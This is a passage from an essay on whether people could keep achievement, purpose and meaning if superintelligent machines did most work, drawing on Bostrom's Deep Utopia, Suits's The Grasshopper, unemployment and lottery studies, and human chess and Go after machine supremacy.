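| Mathematician proving a theorem that machines have already proved | Low, unless her proof explains more | Full, if she doesn't look at theirs | High, but she could avoid it | Yes |
| Chess player in a human tournament | Neutral, as before | Full, because the rules forbid computer help | High | Yes |
| Parent | High | Smaller, if machines do much of the care | Lower, if machines take the night shifts | Mostly |
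| Voter | High, but a machine might have chosen better | Tiny, as before | Low | Yes, where voting is optional |

The chess player keeps everything on the list, but the mathematician loses the most. After the machine proofs of 2026, she could still look for an explanation that other people can follow, but a superintelligent system would presumably explain better too. She would still have her own understanding, which is valuable to her and perhaps to her students.

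Whether a machine can do better than a parent depends on how we describe the result. A machine might be better at raising a healthy, kind child, but it can't make it true that the child's father read to him every night. An election result has always been a joint achievement, and few people have voted because they expected to decide one alone.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies and doubt most of them. Employers could offer more companionship and autonomy, but these may feel hollow to someone whose job is stapling papers. Workers could carve their own designs into machine-made furniture, if customers want that. People could take pride in what their team achieves, unless their own part is marginal. Or they could look for achievement outside work, in sports, art and family projects, although automation may spread to those too. Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* separates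 the claim that some gaps will appear from the stronger claim that people will have fewer chances for achievement overall. The mathematician's case supports only the weaker claim, because she might find achievement in another activity, such as chess.

### Bostrom's defense of a life without necessary work

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. In shallow redundancy, the lesser of the two degrees he distinguishes, machines do the paid work, except perhaps in jobs where customers insist on a conscious provider. People can still garden, keep fit, study and raise children.

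In deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical point. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) gives two examples from *Deep Utopia* in his review of the book. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned their muscles while they slept, or to study if AI could edit new knowledge into their brains. In another review, Chace writes that Bostrom thinks parenting could lose its practical point too, because robots might be better parents and children would take up only a small part of a very long life.

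Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical needs hold a life together much as an insect's hard shell holds its soft parts. To replace that shell, he offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence", each adding something the previous ones lack:

1. Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they associate it with drug addiction.
2. Rich experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a deep truth.
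3. Activity, for people who think that doing things is valuable in itself.
4. Artificial purpose, a goal someone adopts in order to have something to pursue. Golfers don't need the ball in the hole, and they make the goal harder by allowing only clubs.
5. Natural purpose, which exists without anyone inventing it to keep busy. In Bostrom's account, it would come mainly from ties to other people and to traditions.

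Natural purposes can survive because some wishes specify who should fulfill them. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, and he wants her to be happy, he has to learn the song himself because a robot can't fulfill her wish. Likewise, a family that sent robots to perform its religious rituals would not be keeping the tradition.

Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honoring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He says hunger, illness and injustice hide these values, as the sun hides the stars during the day.

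Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reads these layers as answers to increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who rejects drug-like bliss can appreciate art, and someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest. But for people who want to make a difference, the reviewer finds the answers gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. Bostrom concedes that such a bare example is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. The wedding song shows why he may be right, since the woman didn't request it in order to give her brother something to do.

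Meaning may be harder to rescue than purpose. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in a deeply redundant world could do. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. Wolf's account suggests it would be enough only if admiration can itself be a form of active engagement, since someone who only admires an organ isn't doing anything about it. Hammerton also complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, so readers can't tell whether the trade is worth it.

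Altering people's minds so that they enjoy what they do wouldn't settle the question of purpose either. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who rewires himself to delight in carving chair legs. Peer isn't bored even after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but his life is still extremely boring.

### Games as chosen obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits made a bolder case in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, which The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes at length. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

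- The goal is a state of affairs that anyone could describe without knowing the game, in this case a ball in a hole.
- The means are the ones the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules prohibit more efficient means, such as carrying the ball.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. Suits called this the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for play.

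Better machines don't make games pointless, because winning a game means reaching its goal within the rules. A ball can end up in a hole in many ways, but a golfer who secretly carries it there hasn't won, even if she collects the prize money. If a machine puts the ball in the hole for her, it gives her something she never wanted for its own sake.

Suits then argued that the purpose of work is play. Sensible people give up something good, such as an afternoon's leisure, only when they must to get something better, and they try to make fewer such sacrifices. If they succeeded completely, there would be no work left, and whatever they did would have to be worth doing for its own sake. Suits's Grasshopper is based on the one in Aesop's fable that sings all summer and starves in winter. He says the only argument against a life of play is that "at present one dies if one does not work", an argument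 that superintelligence might remove.

His opponent in the dialogue, Skepticus, objects that people want to be partly grasshoppers and partly ants. In the last chapter, Suits anticipated a deeper problem. One inhabitant of his utopia builds houses by hand although machines could give him any house he wanted, and another does science although computers already hold all the answers. Both choose a less efficient method for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition both are playing games. The Grasshopper fears that if such people realized this, they might decide their lives weren't worth living, or persuade themselves that houses built by hand were better.

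### Whether chosen purposes are make-believe

The builder's unease is reasonable, because his work used to keep a family dry and now no one needs it. Bostrom himself raises the same objection when he calls artificial purposes "fake purposes in some sense", compared with the many things that need doing today.

One reply is that only the need is artificial. The builder's skill is real, and if he measures badly, his roof will leak. Danaher and Nyholm make a similar point about Lee Sedol. In their view, his Go titles did the world neither good nor harm, but they showed excellence that deserves praise.

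Their own rule against pointless difficulty would count against this reply only if refusing to read a machine's proof made mathematics harder for no reason, and that depends on what the mathematician wants. Avoiding the proof is silly if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but if she wants to find a proof herself, reading the machine's would defeat the purpose, just as carrying the ball to the hole would in golf.

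People also value games today partly because they are a change from everything else. A surgeon who plays chess on Sundays might not want to play it all week. *Utopia and the meaning of life* reads Suits's utopia as a way of teaching people to look for challenges they value for their own sake. People can do this without giving up every other purpose. A paper excerpted by Ethical Psychology criticizes a utopia of games and looks for meaning in kinds of social work and in more passive ways of relating to meaningful things. This would suit people who don't enjoy competition. But a machine might be better at social work too, so the person being helped would have to care who the helper is.

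Astral Codex Ten doubts that even games would survive unchanged. Suppose scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years. The winner of a contest would then be whoever followed the perfect program most faithfully, and someone might lose because she missed a session to attend a funeral. That would ruin weightlifting as a spectator sport, but not necessarily for the lifters. Many people run marathons even though they know they won't win and can roughly predict their finishing time.

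If help were always available, though, a climber might find it hard to take the danger seriously. The reviewer highlights Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia doesn't apply and nobody comes to the rescue, then asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she has changed her mind. Somebody would have to decide whether to allow zones where calls for help go unanswered. The reviewer points out that, because of such questions, politics would also remain a source of purpose.

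### How much people depend on work for purpose

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) expects people to lose little meaning if AI goes surprisingly well. He argues that meaning exists only in what people are doing now, so those who look for it in a better future overlook it. He adds that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, while many others enjoy their coworkers' company but find the work tedious, and might be happier in an improved kind of village life.

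Teslo (2026) is much more worried in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*. She thinks people fear losing agency, status and a social role as well as a paycheck, so promises of cures won't reassure them. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 percent were worried about AI taking jobs. In another poll, Americans strongly preferred policies that create good-paying jobs to direct income support.

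The polls don't prove her interpretation. People might prefer a well-paid job because they expect government payments to be small or unreliable, a sensible worry if they would have no power to defend those payments. Chapman gives no figures for how many people find their work meaningful. Even someone bored by their tasks may value being the one who supports their children, so losing the job could hurt them more than their complaints about it suggest.

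### Unemployment, lotteries and cash payments

The classic study of mass unemployment points toward Teslo's view. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. About three quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief. The researchers used interviews, household records, time diaries and direct observation, including timing how fast people walked down the main street.

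The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the local library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although it had stopped charging for them. Men walked more slowly than women, stopped more often, and had trouble accounting for their days. The women still had households to run, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

But the villagers were also poor, and hunger and worry could explain much of their apathy. The study had no comparison village with generous benefits. The difference between men and women is probably its most relevant finding for a world with superintelligence, because both were poor but the women still had work that others needed. Machines that ran the household would remove that difference.

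Lottery winners, by contrast, gain money without losing opportunities to work. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 major winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness. Much larger Swedish studies have since used lotteries as natural experiments. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners cut their annual earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, so a person who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and this effect had not faded after more than a decade, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

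So having money doesn't seem to make people lose their sense of purpose, at least while they can keep their jobs. Most winners kept working, and those who stopped chose to. The winners also lived among people who still needed one another's work.

The trial run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, is closer to a basic income. Starting in late 2020, it randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 similar people to receive $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about one to two hours less a week than the others, and their leisure time increased more than their time on any other activity. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

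| Case | Did people have enough money? | Could they still find work? | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | No | Hardly | Whole community without jobs, but poverty may explain the apathy |
| Swedish lotteries | Yes, with large prizes | Yes | Lasting wealth, but winners could keep their roles |
| OpenResearch | More than before, for three years | Yes | Guaranteed cash, but too little and too short to live without working |

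A better test would give everyone in a town a permanent, comfortable income and remove their jobs, but no study has done that. Even in such a town, people would still need one another as parents, neighbors and volunteers. Nobody has yet lived in a world of deep redundancy, so the evidence bears on shallow redundancy at most.

### Chess and Go after machine supremacy

Many people have already spent years playing games that machines play better. In *Why Does Anyone Do Anything?*, Cheadle describes learning chess after the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As a teenager he studied openings, played friends between tournament rounds and eventually won some tournaments, although computers were already stronger than any human.

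Many others took up chess too, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. That figure includes inactive accounts, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* drew in many new players, but chess clearly didn't die out when people lost to machines. Players also began to use computers to improve their game.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and played new moves more often. The study shows that human skill can keep growing after machines surpass it, but it doesn't show whether the players enjoyed the game as much.

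Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles when AlphaGo beat him four games to one, and he retired in November 2019. According to Danaher and Nyholm, he told reporters that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. He was also 36, and most Go champions are younger, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

The four criteria for achievement don't explain his despair, because another title in 2020 would have taken as much skill and effort as one in 2010. He had lost the chance to be the best Go player, human or machine. Most players never had that chance. Losing to machines may therefore hurt people at the top of a field more than amateurs, who were used to others being better and could go on playing much as before.

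Both games suit human players unusually well, because the rules exclude computer help and the results never had to be useful. Medical research, however, is meant to help patients, who will not want it reserved for humans if a machine can find cures faster.

### Whether the result has to matter or only be one's own

We can tell how much a purpose depends on the result by asking how the person would feel if somebody else had already achieved it. A medical researcher should be delighted if a machine cures her patients. If she is also a little disappointed, she wanted to be the one who cured them. That wish is understandable, but it wouldn't justify making patients wait. A man whose sister asked him to sing at her wedding would have less reason to be pleased if he arrived to find that someone else had sung the song, because she had wanted him to sing it.

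Choosing aims involves both kinds of wish. The residents of the town choosing between a pool and a library want the better building, but they may also want to choose it themselves. But choosing takes an evening, and if machines then design, build and run the library, the residents have little left to do for it. Like AlphaGo's designers, they could take credit for starting something but not for how it turned out. They would get more purpose from the library if they also read to children there on Saturdays.

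Whether telling stories gives someone a purpose depends a lot on the listeners. A grandfather who tells his grandchildren how he left his village may ramble and get the dates wrong. A machine could tell the story better, and the children might prefer its version most evenings. But he was there, and if they want to hear it from him, he has a reason to tell it, however well a machine tells it. If they stop asking, he can write it down for himself, but that is harder to call a purpose they gave him.

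Such natural purposes are therefore vulnerable to changes in what other people want. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, although some of her other friends no longer prefer talking to people. Bostrom wonders whether the dislike of artificial companions is just a habit of older generations. If everyone came to prefer the company of machines, a person could still have pleasure and games, but few people would want anything that only that person could give.

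It is also not enough for an activity to be one's own. The man copying *War and Peace* is doing it himself, and Peer carved every one of his chair legs. On Wolf's account, the activity must also be worth someone's devotion. Telling grandchildren where they come from, even badly, meets that condition more easily than copying a novel does.

People who want their work to matter to strangers would have the most trouble finding a substitute for it. Astral Codex Ten observes that most people already live without changing society or pursuing a great mission. But a bus driver today can at least know that his passengers rely on him to get to work.
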